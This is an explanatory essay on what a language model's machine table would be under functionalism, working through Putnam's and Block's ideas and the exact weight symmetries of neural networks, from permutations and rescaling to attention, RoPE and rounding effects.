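# Neural network weight symmetries and what counts as a network's machine table

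## What a machine table is, and where a language model's weights fit in

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called its weights. A large model has many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the network does some job well, which for a language model is predicting how a text continues. Many different settings of the weights make a network compute exactly the same thing, and training runs that start from different random numbers produce networks that have different weights but behave almost alike.

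Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that whether a system has a mind depends on how its states lead to one another and to behaviour, not on what it is made of. In an early and influential version of the theory, one could in principle write that pattern down as a list, called the machine table. To apply the theory to a language model, one has to decide what the model's table is. It might be the function that the network computes, the network's internal organisation, or the exact values of its weights. The answer affects whether two models with different weights could share a belief, and whether a belief could be a particular set of weights.

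### Functionalism and the machine table

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple functionalist account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to cause anxiety, wincing, and the belief that something is wrong with the body. On this account, anything in a state with that role is in pain. In humans the state may be a certain kind of nerve activity. A Martian with silicon insides could also be in pain, though its state would have to be something else.

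Philosophers call a kind of mental state multiply realizable if several kinds of physical state can play its part. Hilary Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, used this idea to argue against the theory that pain is a state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain, and that no creature incapable of pain could be in. The defender then has to do the same for hunger and every other psychological state. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that at least one of these attempts would fail, which would be enough to refute the theory.

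Researchers disagree about how often nature works this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science offers memory as a likely case, since humans depend on the hippocampus for it and bees on their mushroom bodies, but it also reports objections. Experimenters redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and this once looked like a clear case of the same sense in different tissue. Sceptics reply that these ferrets see far worse than ordinary ones, and that the redirected cortex has grown some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Neural networks provide examples that don't depend on the biology, because some changes to a network's weights provably leave the function it computes unchanged.

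Putnam made the notion of a role precise with the machine table, an idea from the theory of computation. A machine table is a list of rules, each specifying what output the machine gives and what state it goes into when it receives a certain input in a certain state. Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, gives the example of a Coke machine that accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents). If a Coke costs ten cents, two states are enough.

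| State now | Coin in | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | nickel | nothing | S2 |
| S1 | dime | a Coke | S1 |
| S2 | nickel | a Coke | S1 |
| S2 | dime | a Coke and a nickel | S1 |

S1 means that the customer has paid nothing yet and S2 that the customer has paid five cents, but the table doesn't depend on these descriptions. In S2, a nickel brings a Coke and a return to S1, and a dime brings the same plus a nickel in change. These responses are all that defines S2. Gears, a chip or a clerk behind a panel could implement the table.

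The same nickel gets nothing in S1 and a Coke in S2. Putnam's account differed from behaviourism in this dependence on internal state, since behaviourism tried to define mental states by stimulus and response alone. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, believing that it will rain is a tendency to pick up an umbrella after looking at the weather report if one is also in the state of wanting to stay dry. Putnam also let the rules be probabilistic, so for each state and input the table gives the probabilities of the next state and of the outputs.

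A machine table also specifies what the machine would do with inputs it never receives, such as coins that nobody inserts. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, imagines someone who shouts "one" twice at a bucket of water and afterwards pairs the bucket's physical condition at each moment with a state of a small counting automaton. This pairing doesn't show that the bucket has the automaton's table, because nothing ensures that the bucket would have done the right thing if the shout had been "zero". A system has a given table only if it would also have followed the rows that were not used, so a log of what it has done, however long, is not enough to determine which table it has.

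One object can have many machine tables. Putnam used "Description" for a true statement that a system's states are related as some table specifies, and held that a system has a functional organisation only relative to a Description. Someone who repairs vending machines might add states for a jammed chute and an empty rack to a machine's table, and both the original and the expanded table would be true of that machine. Putnam conceded that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. Having many true tables matters little for a Coke machine, but it is the source of much of the disagreement about language models.

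### Units, layers and weights

A neural network can produce the Coke machine's table by arithmetic. The network is made of units. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and one more number (the bias), and applies a simple fixed rule to the sum. A common rule replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves any other sum unchanged. The result is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Biases count as weights too, because training also sets them.

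Let *s* stand for the state, with 0 for S1 and 1 for S2, and let *c* stand for the coin, with 1 for a nickel and 0 for a dime. Two hidden units will do:

A = max(0, *c* − *s*)

B = max(0, *s* − *c*)

The network then has three outputs:

next state = A

Coke = 1 − A

change = B

If a dime goes into the machine when it is in S2, then *s* = 1 and *c* = 0, so A = max(0, −1) = 0 and B = max(0, 1) = 1. The next state is 0, which is S1, and the customer gets one Coke and one nickel. This matches the bottom row of the table, and the network reproduces the other three rows as well. Counting the zeros, the network has fifteen weights: four into the hidden units, six out of them, and five biases. The table has only twelve entries if Coke and change each get a column, so it is shorter to write down.

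Together with the architecture, meaning the wiring of the units and the fixed operation inside each, the weights are a rule for generating the machine table, not the table itself. For a given architecture, each setting of the weights *w* determines one network function *f_w*, which maps every possible input to the network's output. Different settings can determine the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections, or doubling the weights into a unit and halving those out of it, can change the weights without changing the function.

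### A frozen language model as a state machine

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model is frozen when its weights no longer change, as is usually the case once it is in service. Most language models are transformers, which process a new token roughly as follows. The model looks up the token's vector, a list of numbers learned in training, and each layer adds to that vector. Part of what a layer adds comes from earlier tokens through an operation called attention. The layer has a stored key and value for each earlier token, and it mixes the values in proportions that depend on how well the keys match the current vector. The rest comes from units much like A and B. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Sampling software then draws one token, appends it to the text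 and feeds it back into the model.

All the intermediate numbers are called activations. *Hidden state* sometimes has a narrower meaning. *Beyond tokens* (2026), for example, uses it only for the output of a complete transformer block.

*Bottlenecked Transformers* (2025) puts the whole process into an equation, which in words comes to this:

(new state, next-token probabilities) = F_w(old state, token)

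The state is the collection of stored keys and values, and F_w is the model with its weights. This has the form of a line in a machine table, with a formula in place of the entries. The old state and the incoming token determine the new state, as *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) also explains. The only random step is when the software samples a token.

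Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, worked out how large the written table would be if whole texts were the states. Their toy case has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context window (the longest text the model can take in) of three tokens, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible texts. They trained a small model on a sequence of forty digits and extracted from it the 14-by-14 grid of probabilities of moving from one text to another. Only 28 of the 196 cells can be above zero, because each text can only be followed by the same text with a 0 or a 1 added, minus the oldest digit if the window was already full.

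For GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020 with 175 billion weights, the same count gives about 10^9632 non-zero entries. The Coke machine had more weights than entries, but GPT-3's weights are a compact rule for a table far too large to write out. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 5 × 10^11 tokens, so the training data covered almost none of the table's entries.

Most of those rows start from gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) argues that grammar and sense greatly reduce the number of texts that matter, because only a few tokens can sensibly follow any given text. But if a functionalist left the gibberish out, two models that agree on every sensible text and differ on nonsense would have the same table, although they compute different functions.

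Even with the architecture given, the weights don't fully determine how a language model behaves. Its behavior also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of the next token is. When Zekri and colleagues varied the temperature of a toy model, it settled into its long-run pattern of texts after about 30 steps at a temperature of 2 and after 300 at 1. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million steps. So if the sampling software counts as part of the machine, one set of weights can go with many machine tables.

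Accounts differ on whether the table is finite. In *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, Oren, Hassid and colleagues (2024) note that each new token adds a key and a value to a transformer's store in every layer, and they argue that only the computer's memory limits the size of the state. Zekri and colleagues drop the oldest token when the window is full, which keeps their machine finite, as Putnam's machines were. Every actual computer has limited memory, so the table is finite in practice on either account.

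### Three choices of state

Zekri and colleagues used texts as the states, and Oren and colleagues used stored keys and values. With frozen weights, each text produces exactly one set of activations, so the two choices can look like the same thing.

A model's state can be written as either its stored keys and values or its residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds, without losing information. Keys and values follow by fixed arithmetic from the residual stream. In *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the stored keys and values from six models with 135 million to 4 billion weights, then recomputed them from scratch. When the software always picked the most likely token, all six models produced the same 30 tokens as before. (In layers where attention reaches back only over a sliding window, rebuilding the keys also requires a token's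 position within the window.) The finding is less surprising than the title suggests, because the residual vectors at the bottom of the network are just the vectors of the tokens themselves, so the claim includes the truism that the text determines whatever comes next.

Texts and activations still sort machines differently. Suppose someone builds the Coke machine again with four hidden units, one for each row of the table:

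max(0, *c* − *s*), max(0, 1 − *s* − *c*), max(0, *s* + *c* − 1), max(0, *s* − *c*)

For each combination of state and coin, exactly one of these units has activation 1 and the rest have 0, and the active unit determines the right outputs. This machine responds to every coin as the two-unit machine does, but the two-unit machine compares the coin with the state, while this one looks up a row. The two machines have the same table if it lists only S1, S2, coins and Cokes, but different tables if it also lists the hidden activations between coin and Coke.

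So far the weights have been constants in the rule and not part of the states. Whether they should remain constants depends on whether the machine can learn. Suppose the Coke machine has a price dial inside. If the maker has soldered it at ten cents, the price is not part of the state and only affects what the table's rows contain. If some input can turn the dial, its position has to be part of the state, because otherwise the table could not specify what the machine does with the next nickel. Weights are like the adjustable dial because training changes them, so a table for a model in training needs states that include both activations and weights.

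Putnam gives some reason to include learning in the machine table, since he suggested that a system capable of pain needs something like an inductive logic, an ability to "learn from experience". A frozen model can do a version of this by picking up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Zekri and colleagues describe this in-context learning as adaptation without any update to the parameters. If that is enough learning, the weights can stay constant. But a model with frozen weights and no outside record doesn't qualify if a learner has to carry something from one conversation to the next.

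What the model's machine table is depends on what counts as the model's state. On the function view, the state is the text so far and the table is the network function, so any two networks that compute the same function have the same table. On the organisation view, the state is the hidden activations, and the table is the pattern of cause and effect among the network's hidden states, regardless of how those states are labelled. On the exact-weights view, the state also includes the weights that learning can change, so networks with different weights have different tables even if they give the same output for every input.

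### Standing beliefs

At any moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers call this a standing belief, one that a person holds while not using it. They call a thought occurrent while the person is having it, as when the sleeper wakes and answers a quiz question about France's capital.

If a language model can have beliefs at all, its occurrent thoughts would most naturally be its activations, which arise only while it is processing text. After a conversation ends and the computer clears its memory, all that remains of the model is a file of weights on a disk. If the model still believes then that Paris is the capital of France, only the weights could hold that belief, so one might conclude that the belief is some of those weights.

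Standing beliefs are hard to fit into Putnam's scheme. His mental states are states in the machine table, and if those states are texts or activations, frozen weights are not among them. The weights instead help determine which table the network has. A standing belief, such as one about Paris, would then have to be a feature of the whole table, spread across all the rows that involve Paris. A state in Putnam's table is also a Total State, which covers the whole system at once, whereas a believer has thousands of beliefs at the same time and can lose one while keeping the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most functionalists now define a mental state by its place in a psychological theory instead, because table states are total states. On either approach, a belief about Paris can be at most a part or an aspect of what the whole network is doing.

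Can a model's standing belief that Paris is the capital of France be the same thing as a particular set of its weights? Suppose a second network has different weights but gives the same probabilities after every possible text. If the belief is the first network's weights, the second network lacks it, even though we could not tell the networks apart by talking to them. For both networks to have the belief, it must be something their different weights have in common.

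## Weight changes that leave the function exactly the same

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output exactly the same for every input, and a symmetry copy is the resulting network. Anyone who has the weights can make a symmetry copy without training, by reordering and rescaling them. On the function view, all symmetry copies of a network share one machine table, while on the exact-weights view they have different ones. It therefore matters how many copies there are and how much of a network's internal workings a symmetry can change.

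### A network with two hidden units

Take a network with one input *x*, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1)

The Coke machine's hidden units apply the rectified linear unit (ReLU) function, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). At x = 2, both units have an activation of 3, so the output is 3·3 − 3 = 6.

Swapping the two units leaves the function the same because it only changes the order of two terms in a sum. But in a file of weights, a number's position determines which connection it belongs to, so the swap changes six of the seven numbers in the file (the seventh is the output's bias, which is 0). Multiplying everything going into the first unit by 10 and dividing what comes out of it by 10 also leaves the function the same.

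| Network | Into unit 1 | Bias of unit 1 | Out of unit 1 | Into unit 2 | Bias of unit 2 | Out of unit 2 | Output at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Units swapped | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | −3 + 9 = 6 |
| First unit rescaled by 10 | 20 | −10 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.3·30 − 3 = 6 |

The rescaled network matches the original at every *x* because multiplying a number by 10 doesn't change its sign. If 2x − 1 is negative, then so is 20x − 10, and ReLU turns both into zero. If 2x − 1 is positive, the activation is ten times as large, and the outgoing weight cancels this because it is a tenth as large. A negative factor would not work. With a factor of −1, the first unit computes ReLU(1 − 2x), which is zero at x = 2, and the output there drops from 6 to −3.

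Two networks can give the same output at x = 2 and still compute different functions. Averaging each weight of the original with its counterpart in the swapped network gives 2·ReLU(1.5x), which outputs 6 at x = 2, as the original does. But at x = 1 it outputs 3, while the original outputs 1.

### The general formulas

A network with one hidden layer of any size has the form

f(x) = W₂·σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

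where σ is the activation rule, W₁ and b₁ contain the incoming weights and biases with one row per hidden unit, and W₂ contains the outgoing weights with one column per hidden unit. All three of the classic symmetries replace these with

W₁ → MW₁, b₁ → Mb₁, W₂ → W₂M⁻¹

and leave b₂ alone. They differ in which matrices M they allow.

- For a permutation, M reorders the rows. This works for any rule that treats every unit alike.
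- For a rescaling, M is diagonal, with a positive factor for each unit. This works for ReLU, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for positive c.
- For a sign flip, M is diagonal, with 1 or −1 for each unit. This works for tanh, an S-shaped rule with outputs between −1 and 1, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z).

If the example used tanh, its first term could be written as either 3·tanh(2x − 1) or −3·tanh(1 − 2x). Rescaling by 10 would change the function, because tanh(30) is just under 1 while 10·tanh(3) is almost 10.

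In all three cases σ(Mz) = Mσ(z), so M passes through the activation rule and cancels with M⁻¹ on the other side. In *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024) showed that the invertible matrices satisfying this equation are exactly the combinations of permutations and positive rescalings for ReLU, and of permutations and sign flips for tanh. (Whether two networks could compute the same function without being related in this way is a separate question.) With no activation rule, every invertible matrix satisfies the equation, which becomes important for attention.

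In a deeper network, each hidden layer can have its own M. The weight matrix W between two hidden layers then becomes MWN⁻¹, where M belongs to the later layer and N to the earlier one. For example, if a unit rescaled by 10 feeds a unit rescaled by 2, the weight between them is multiplied by 2/10. The input and output layers have to stay as they are, because the user relies on their order and scale.

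Some activation rules allow only permutations. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. GELU(1) is about 0.84 and GELU(2) is about 1.95, so doubling the input more than doubles the output, and rescaling changes the network's function. Sign flips also change it, since GELU(−1) is about −0.16 rather than −0.84.

### How many copies there are

A hidden layer with *n* units has *n*! orderings, where *n*! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to *n*. Two units have 2 orderings and ten units have 3,628,800. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 3,072 hidden units in the feed-forward part of each layer, and 3,072! is about 10^9381. It has twelve such layers, and we can reorder the units in each one independently, so there are about 10^112,576 orderings. Each ordering gives a different list of weights as long as no two units in a layer are identical.

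According to the survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Robert Hecht-Nielsen described the permutation symmetry in 1990 and used it to show that a search for good weights need not cover the whole space. For a layer of *h* units, he constructed a cone-shaped region that takes up only 1/*h* of the space but still contains a permuted copy of every network. He also proved that there is a smallest region to search, in which no two networks are permutations of each other. In the two-unit example, we could require the first unit's outgoing weight to be at least as large as the second's, which cuts the space in half and excludes the swapped network.

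The orbit of a network under a group of symmetries is the set of all copies those symmetries produce. The example network's orbit has two members under permutations alone. Adding rescaling makes the orbit infinite, because each of the two units can be rescaled by any positive factor. The rescaled copies of the original network form a smooth two-dimensional surface in the seven-dimensional space of weights, and the rescaled copies of the swapped network form another. The two surfaces never meet, because the first unit's outgoing weight is positive in the original and negative in the swapped network, and rescaling by a positive factor doesn't change a weight's sign.

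To compare networks without being misled by rescaling, we can choose a standard member of each orbit. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (Erdogan, 2025) uses a method that scales each hidden unit so that its incoming weight vector has length 1. In the example, the first unit's 2, −1 and 3 and the rescaled copy's 20, −10 and 0.3 both become 1, −0.5 and 6.

### Reordering heads and mixing queries with keys

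In a transformer, each layer runs attention several times in parallel, and each run is called a head. A head has four matrices, here called Q, K, V and O. It multiplies a token's vector by Q to get a query, by K to get a key and by V to get a value. The product of one token's query with another token's key is a score, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to 1. The head mixes the values in those proportions and multiplies the mixture by O, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

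An attention layer sums its heads' outputs, so reordering the heads doesn't change the function. GPT-2 small has twelve heads per layer, which gives each layer another 12! (about 479 million) equivalent orderings.

Between Q and K there is no activation rule, only multiplication. For tokens with vectors x and y (written as rows), the score is

(xQ)·(yK) = x·QKᵀ·yᵀ

apart from a fixed scaling, where ᵀ means that rows and columns change places. Only the product QKᵀ matters. For any invertible matrix A, one can replace Q by QA and K by K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, and A and A⁻¹ cancel in the product. If the head has biases, they need to change too, as *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) sets out.

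Suppose a query is (1, 2) and a key is (3, 1). Their score is 1·3 + 2·1 = 5. If we double the first coordinate of every query and halve the first coordinate of every key, the query becomes (2, 2) and the key becomes (1.5, 1). The score is still 2·1.5 + 2·1 = 5, but the model now stores a different key for this token. If the stored keys and values count as the model's state, the original and rescaled models go through different states but produce the same output.

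A head's value and output matrices, V and O, can also change together without changing the function. The head takes a weighted sum of values, so multiplying every value by an invertible matrix B multiplies the sum by B too. Replacing V with VB therefore leaves the head's output the same if B⁻¹O replaces O. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) contrasts these continuous changes with reordering the heads, a discrete change that only relabels them.

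Adding the same number to all the scores in a softmax leaves the proportions unchanged. Scores of 1 and 2 give about 27% and 73%, and so do scores of 101 and 102. This makes the key biases in GPT-2 redundant. A bias *b* on the keys adds the same amount, query·*b*, to all of a query's scores, so softmax removes it. One could set all 768 key biases in a layer to any numbers without changing the function.

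The same trick works at the end of a language model, where softmax turns one raw score per token, called a logit, into probabilities. If the model has a separate matrix for this last step, adding the same vector to every token's weights shifts all the logits by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This is a symmetry if the model's output is the probabilities, as it is here, but not if the output is the logits.

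In GPT-2 small, each head works with vectors of 64 numbers, so A and B have 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries each. A layer's twelve heads therefore have 98,304 freely adjustable numbers, about 4% of the 2.36 million entries in the layer's Q, K, V and O matrices. With a single head of the full width of 768, the share would be exactly half. Splitting attention into heads removes most of the redundancy. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) is about this effect, and puts the share of parameters that have "meaning" at about 90% for some kinds of plain multi-head network.

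*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes all of these changes for one attention layer without biases. Every such change consists of reordering the heads, then choosing an A and a B for each head.

### What rotary position encoding takes away

Attention as described so far ignores word order. GPT-2 fixes this by adding a position vector to each token's vector, which changes the input to attention but not the symmetries. Many newer models use rotary position encoding (RoPE) instead. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart the two tokens are.

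For tokens at positions m and n, the score is now

x·Q·R·Kᵀ·yᵀ

where R is a rotation that depends on m − n. With R in the middle, A and A⁻¹ no longer meet, and they cancel only if A can move past R. The earlier example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the distance between the tokens turns the query by 90 degrees, which takes (1, 2) to (−2, 1). Its score with the key (3, 1) is −6 + 1 = −5. In the copy with the first coordinates doubled and halved, the query (2, 2) turns into (−2, 2), and its score with (1.5, 1) is −3 + 2 = −1. The copy computes a different function.

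Doubling both coordinates of the query and halving both coordinates of the key would have left the score unchanged: (−4, 2)·(1.5, 0.5) = −6 + 1 = −5. Rotating a pair of coordinates by the same extra angle in queries and keys also preserves the score, because the order of two rotations in a plane doesn't matter. Tran and colleagues show that only these changes remain, with one rotation and one change of scale for each pair of coordinates. For a head with 64 coordinates, the query-key freedom falls from 4,096 numbers to 64. The value-output freedom stays at 4,096, since RoPE doesn't affect the values.

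*GaugeQuant* (2026) and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) find an even smaller set, with one free angle per pair, which would be 32 numbers for the same head. The results don't conflict, because these two papers cover only rotations, not changes of scale.

Many recent models save memory by letting several heads share their keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, 32 query heads share four sets of keys and values. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, rescaled queries and keys in this model and had to use the same factor for all eight query heads in a group, because a single set of keys has to compensate for all of them. Sharing also limits reordering. Query heads can change places within their group, and whole groups can change places, but a head can't move to another group on its own. That leaves about 6 ×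 10^19 orderings per layer, compared with about 3 × 10^35 for 32 independent heads.

### Gated layers and the residual stream

In Llama-style models, the hidden units outside attention also differ from GPT-2's. Each unit has one set of incoming weights for a gate, which applies a smooth activation rule, and another for a linear branch, which applies none. The unit multiplies the two results and sends the product through its outgoing weights. As Kim shows, multiplying the weights into the linear branch by a factor and dividing the outgoing weights by the same factor leaves the function unchanged. If the gate gives 0.5, the linear branch gives 4 and the outgoing weight is 3, the unit contributes 0.5·4·3 = 6. A factor of 10 changes the 4 to 40 and the 3 to 0.3, so the unit still contributes 6. The factor can also be negative, because nothing after the linear branch depends on the sign. The gate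 doesn't allow rescaling, for the same reason that GELU doesn't.

TinyLlama has 5,632 such units per layer, each with its own factor, and they can be in any order. But they can't be mixed with each other the way the coordinates of a value can. *GaugeQuant* considers rotating the whole vector of hidden activations and undoing the rotation in the outgoing weights. The output stays the same, but the incoming weights can't absorb the rotation, because the gating acts on each unit separately. The rotation would have to be an extra step for every token, which changes the program and not only the weights.

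The entire model can be rotated through its residual stream. If we multiply all the weights that write to the stream, including the token embeddings, by a rotation, and all the weights that read from it by the inverse rotation, each part of the model receives the same values as before, provided that the steps in between commute with the rotation.

Normalisation, which keeps the numbers in the residual stream at a manageable size, may break the rotation symmetry. RMSNorm, which Llama-style models use, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. This depends only on the vector's length, which rotation doesn't change. LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, also subtracts the average of the entries first, and this breaks the symmetry. For example, LayerNorm turns (3, 4) into (−1, 1), which becomes (−1, −1) when rotated by 90 degrees. Rotating (3, 4) first gives (−4, 3), which LayerNorm turns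 into (−1, 1) instead. Tran and colleagues, who credit the residual-stream symmetry to earlier work by Theus and others, note that it holds strictly only for RMSNorm and that a LayerNorm model must first be rewritten in another form. Without rewriting a LayerNorm model, one can still reorder the coordinates of its stream, because their average and spread don't depend on their order.

Normalisation layers complicate rotation because they usually multiply each coordinate by a learned scale, and rotation mixes coordinates with different scales. Before rotating, one has to fold these scales into the next matrices and set the scales to 1. Kim avoids the issue by relying on exact symmetries and leaving out changes to the residual path, where normalisation can make symmetries approximate or dependent on the implementation.

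Engineers use several of these symmetries to compress models. Kim lists methods that even out the size of the weights in adjacent layers before storing them with fewer digits, and one that rotates a transformer's internal vectors before deleting rows and columns of its weight matrices. The first step produces a symmetry copy, which has different weights but computes the same function. Only the later rounding or deletion changes the function.

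### The same outputs on some inputs, or only the same loss

All the changes so far preserve the output on every possible input. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them from weaker kinds of change, which can look the same in a test.

A data-dependent symmetry preserves the output on a particular set of inputs and may change it elsewhere. Compare the example network with this one:

g(x) = 6·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 4)

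The networks f and g both output 5x − 4 whenever x is 0.5 or more, so their outputs are identical on a test set of numbers between 1 and 100. At x = 0, f gives −1 and g gives −4, so no permutation or rescaling turns one into the other. When every unit is active on all the data, ReLU has no effect there, and many different pairs of units can add up to the same straight line.

Suppose a language model uses separate tables for reading tokens and for predicting them. If a token never occurs in a set of test texts, any change to the vector that the model looks up for that token leaves its outputs on those texts the same. If the token occurs only in gibberish, the change also preserves a machine table that leaves gibberish out.

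Other changes preserve only the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Zhao and colleagues describe a linear network whose loss depends only on the dot products between its output vectors for different inputs. Rotating all the outputs together may change every output but preserves these dot products. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) and (1, 2) is 3 + 8 = 11. Rotating both vectors by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (−2, 1), whose dot product is 8 + 3 = 11.

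Two models can have the same next-word prediction loss but different output probabilities, since the usual loss depends only on the probability given to the word that actually came next. Suppose that "The capital of France is" always continues with "Paris" in the data. One model gives Paris 70%, Lyon 20% and London 10%, and another gives Paris 70%, Lyon 10% and London 20%. Both have a loss of about 0.36 on this sentence. Putnam's table lists the probabilities of the outputs, so the models have different tables.

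The weakest requirement that Zhao and colleagues discuss is that a network's average score over a distribution of data stay the same. The network could then do worse on one text if it did better on another, and the requirement doesn't limit how its performance could change on texts from a different source. An equal average score is therefore very poor evidence that two networks compute the same function.

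### Rounding

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but a computer stores each weight with a limited number of binary digits. In the common 32-bit format, the closest number to 0.3 is about 0.300000012. The rescaled copy of the example network, which has 0.3 as an outgoing weight, still returns exactly 6 at x = 2, but at x = 3 it returns about 11.00000095 instead of 11. A factor of 8 would have avoided the error, because multiplying or dividing by a power of two leaves the stored digits unchanged (unless the number becomes too large or small for the format).

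Permuting hidden units can also change the last digits of the output. The order makes no difference with only two hidden units, but when a computer adds three or more numbers, the result can depend on which it adds first. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Kim measured how large these errors are in real language models by rescaling parts of the models with factors from about an eighth to ten and comparing the logits before and after.

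| Model | What was rescaled | Largest difference in any logit | Changes in the most likely next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | attention | 0.00645 | none |
| GPT-2 large | attention | 0.0000954 | 0.0492% of positions in one test, none in the others |
| TinyLlama | attention | 0.0000372 | none |
| TinyLlama | gated layers | 0.0000620 | none |

The single failure in GPT-2 large amounts to about one position in two thousand. A tiny error rarely changes the most likely token, because it can do so only if two tokens are almost tied for first place. If this happens while the model is writing, though, the different token becomes part of the text, and everything after it can differ.

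On an actual computer, some symmetry copies don't have quite the same function, so someone who wants the machine table to be correct to the last digit could say that they have different tables. Kim notes that some faster ways of carrying out the same multiplications also introduce small errors, and switched one of them off to keep it from disturbing the comparison. A functionalist who counted such differences would have to say that one unchanged file of weights can have different machine tables on two computers.

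## The view that the machine table is the computed function

On the function view, each state of a language model is the text so far, and the model's machine table is its network function. The table doesn't include hidden units or weights, so two networks that compute the same function have the same table, whether they are symmetry copies or have quite different architectures.

### Weights as realizers of the table

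Putnam's definitions seem to suggest this view, because they specify a machine's states only "implicitly", through the transition probabilities in the table. Someone can know which state a system is in, and so a good deal about how it is likely to behave, without knowing what the state is physically. On this view, a file of weights is one of many things that could realize the table, like the gears or the clerk in the Coke machine.

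Putnam's argument against the brain-state theory also applies to weights. Suppose that to believe Paris is the capital of France is to have certain weights at certain values. Then a network has the belief if and only if its weights have those values. Putnam had no proof that hungry mammals and octopuses don't share a physical state that only hungry animals have. But a rescaled copy of a network has different weights and gives the same answer to every question about Paris, so it is a counterexample if it also has the belief. Putnam's argument needs a similar premise, that octopuses get hungry.

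The proposer could instead call the whole orbit a single state. Putnam anticipated a similar move, in which the brain-state theorist defines "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as one physical state, and dismissed it as ad hoc. An orbit is less arbitrary because a formula generates it. But the formula allows only changes that preserve the function, so a theory that relies on the orbit is close to the function view.

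McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, make a similar point about brains. Bechtel and Mundale (1999) defended the brain-state theory by noting that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function, so different species might share a brain state despite physical differences. McGrath and Russin answer that a "brain area" broad enough to include part of an artificial network would have to be defined by function alone. The brain area itself would then be multiply realizable, which the brain-state theory was supposed to deny.

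Some regard deep networks as the most plausible man-made realizations of human abilities so far. But a deep network differs from a human brain much more than it differs from a copy of itself with the units stored in another order, and a sceptic could fairly say that the reordered copy is the same realization with its parts renamed. The four-unit Coke machine is a better analogue of the octopus, because no reordering or rescaling turns it into the two-unit machine.

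McGrath and Russin argue that multiple realizability does not allow a psychologist to ignore the realizers. They use the example of chess. People can play with carved pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so a piece's shape does not make it a pawn. But an observer who had to work out the rules by watching would learn something from seeing that eight pieces in the front row look alike. Researchers studying a language model are in a similar position, because its table is far too large to write out. On the function view, the weights can be excellent evidence about the table without being part of it.

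### Whether this is behaviourism

Putnam took similar behaviour to be "a reason to suspect" similar functional organisation. On the function view, systems that behave identically on all possible inputs have identical organisation by definition. This looks like the behaviourism that Putnam's theory was meant to replace.

The Coke machine shows how the internal states disappear. It is in S2 exactly when the customer has inserted an odd number of nickels since the last dime, or since the start if there has been no dime. The row "in S2, a nickel brings a Coke" can therefore become "after an odd run of nickels, another nickel brings a Coke". Once every row has this form, what remains is a list of conditionals from past and present coins to responses. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gives a list of input-output conditionals as a first approximation to what a behavioural disposition is.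 A behaviourist could accept every line. (A language model's text also contains the model's own earlier output, but that is as public as the user's questions.)

The function view has a partial defence. An animal's past stimuli are gone and only their effects remain, so it would be artificial to call its history a present state. With a frozen language model, however, the software stores the text and could discard every activation between tokens without changing the probabilities of what comes next. The states in the table are therefore real and have real effects. But the table omits everything that happens between reading the text and choosing the token, and Putnam's main counterexample to behaviourism concerns this kind of omission.

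Putnam imagines two animals whose motor nerves have all been cut. Both can do almost nothing, whatever happens to them, so they have the same behavioural dispositions. But if one animal's pain fibres are intact and the other's are cut, only the first feels pain.

A similar operation is easy to perform on a language model with a separate output matrix. Setting that matrix and any output bias to zero makes every logit zero, so softmax gives every token the same probability after every text. After this change, a trained model and an untrained one with the same vocabulary have the same network function. Yet the trained model's earlier layers still respond to a question about France exactly as they did before. On the function view, the two models have the same table, so any belief that depends only on the table belongs to both or to neither. A defender can say that it belongs to neither, because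 a model that can no longer use a belief no longer has it, but this answer is much harder to accept for the animals.

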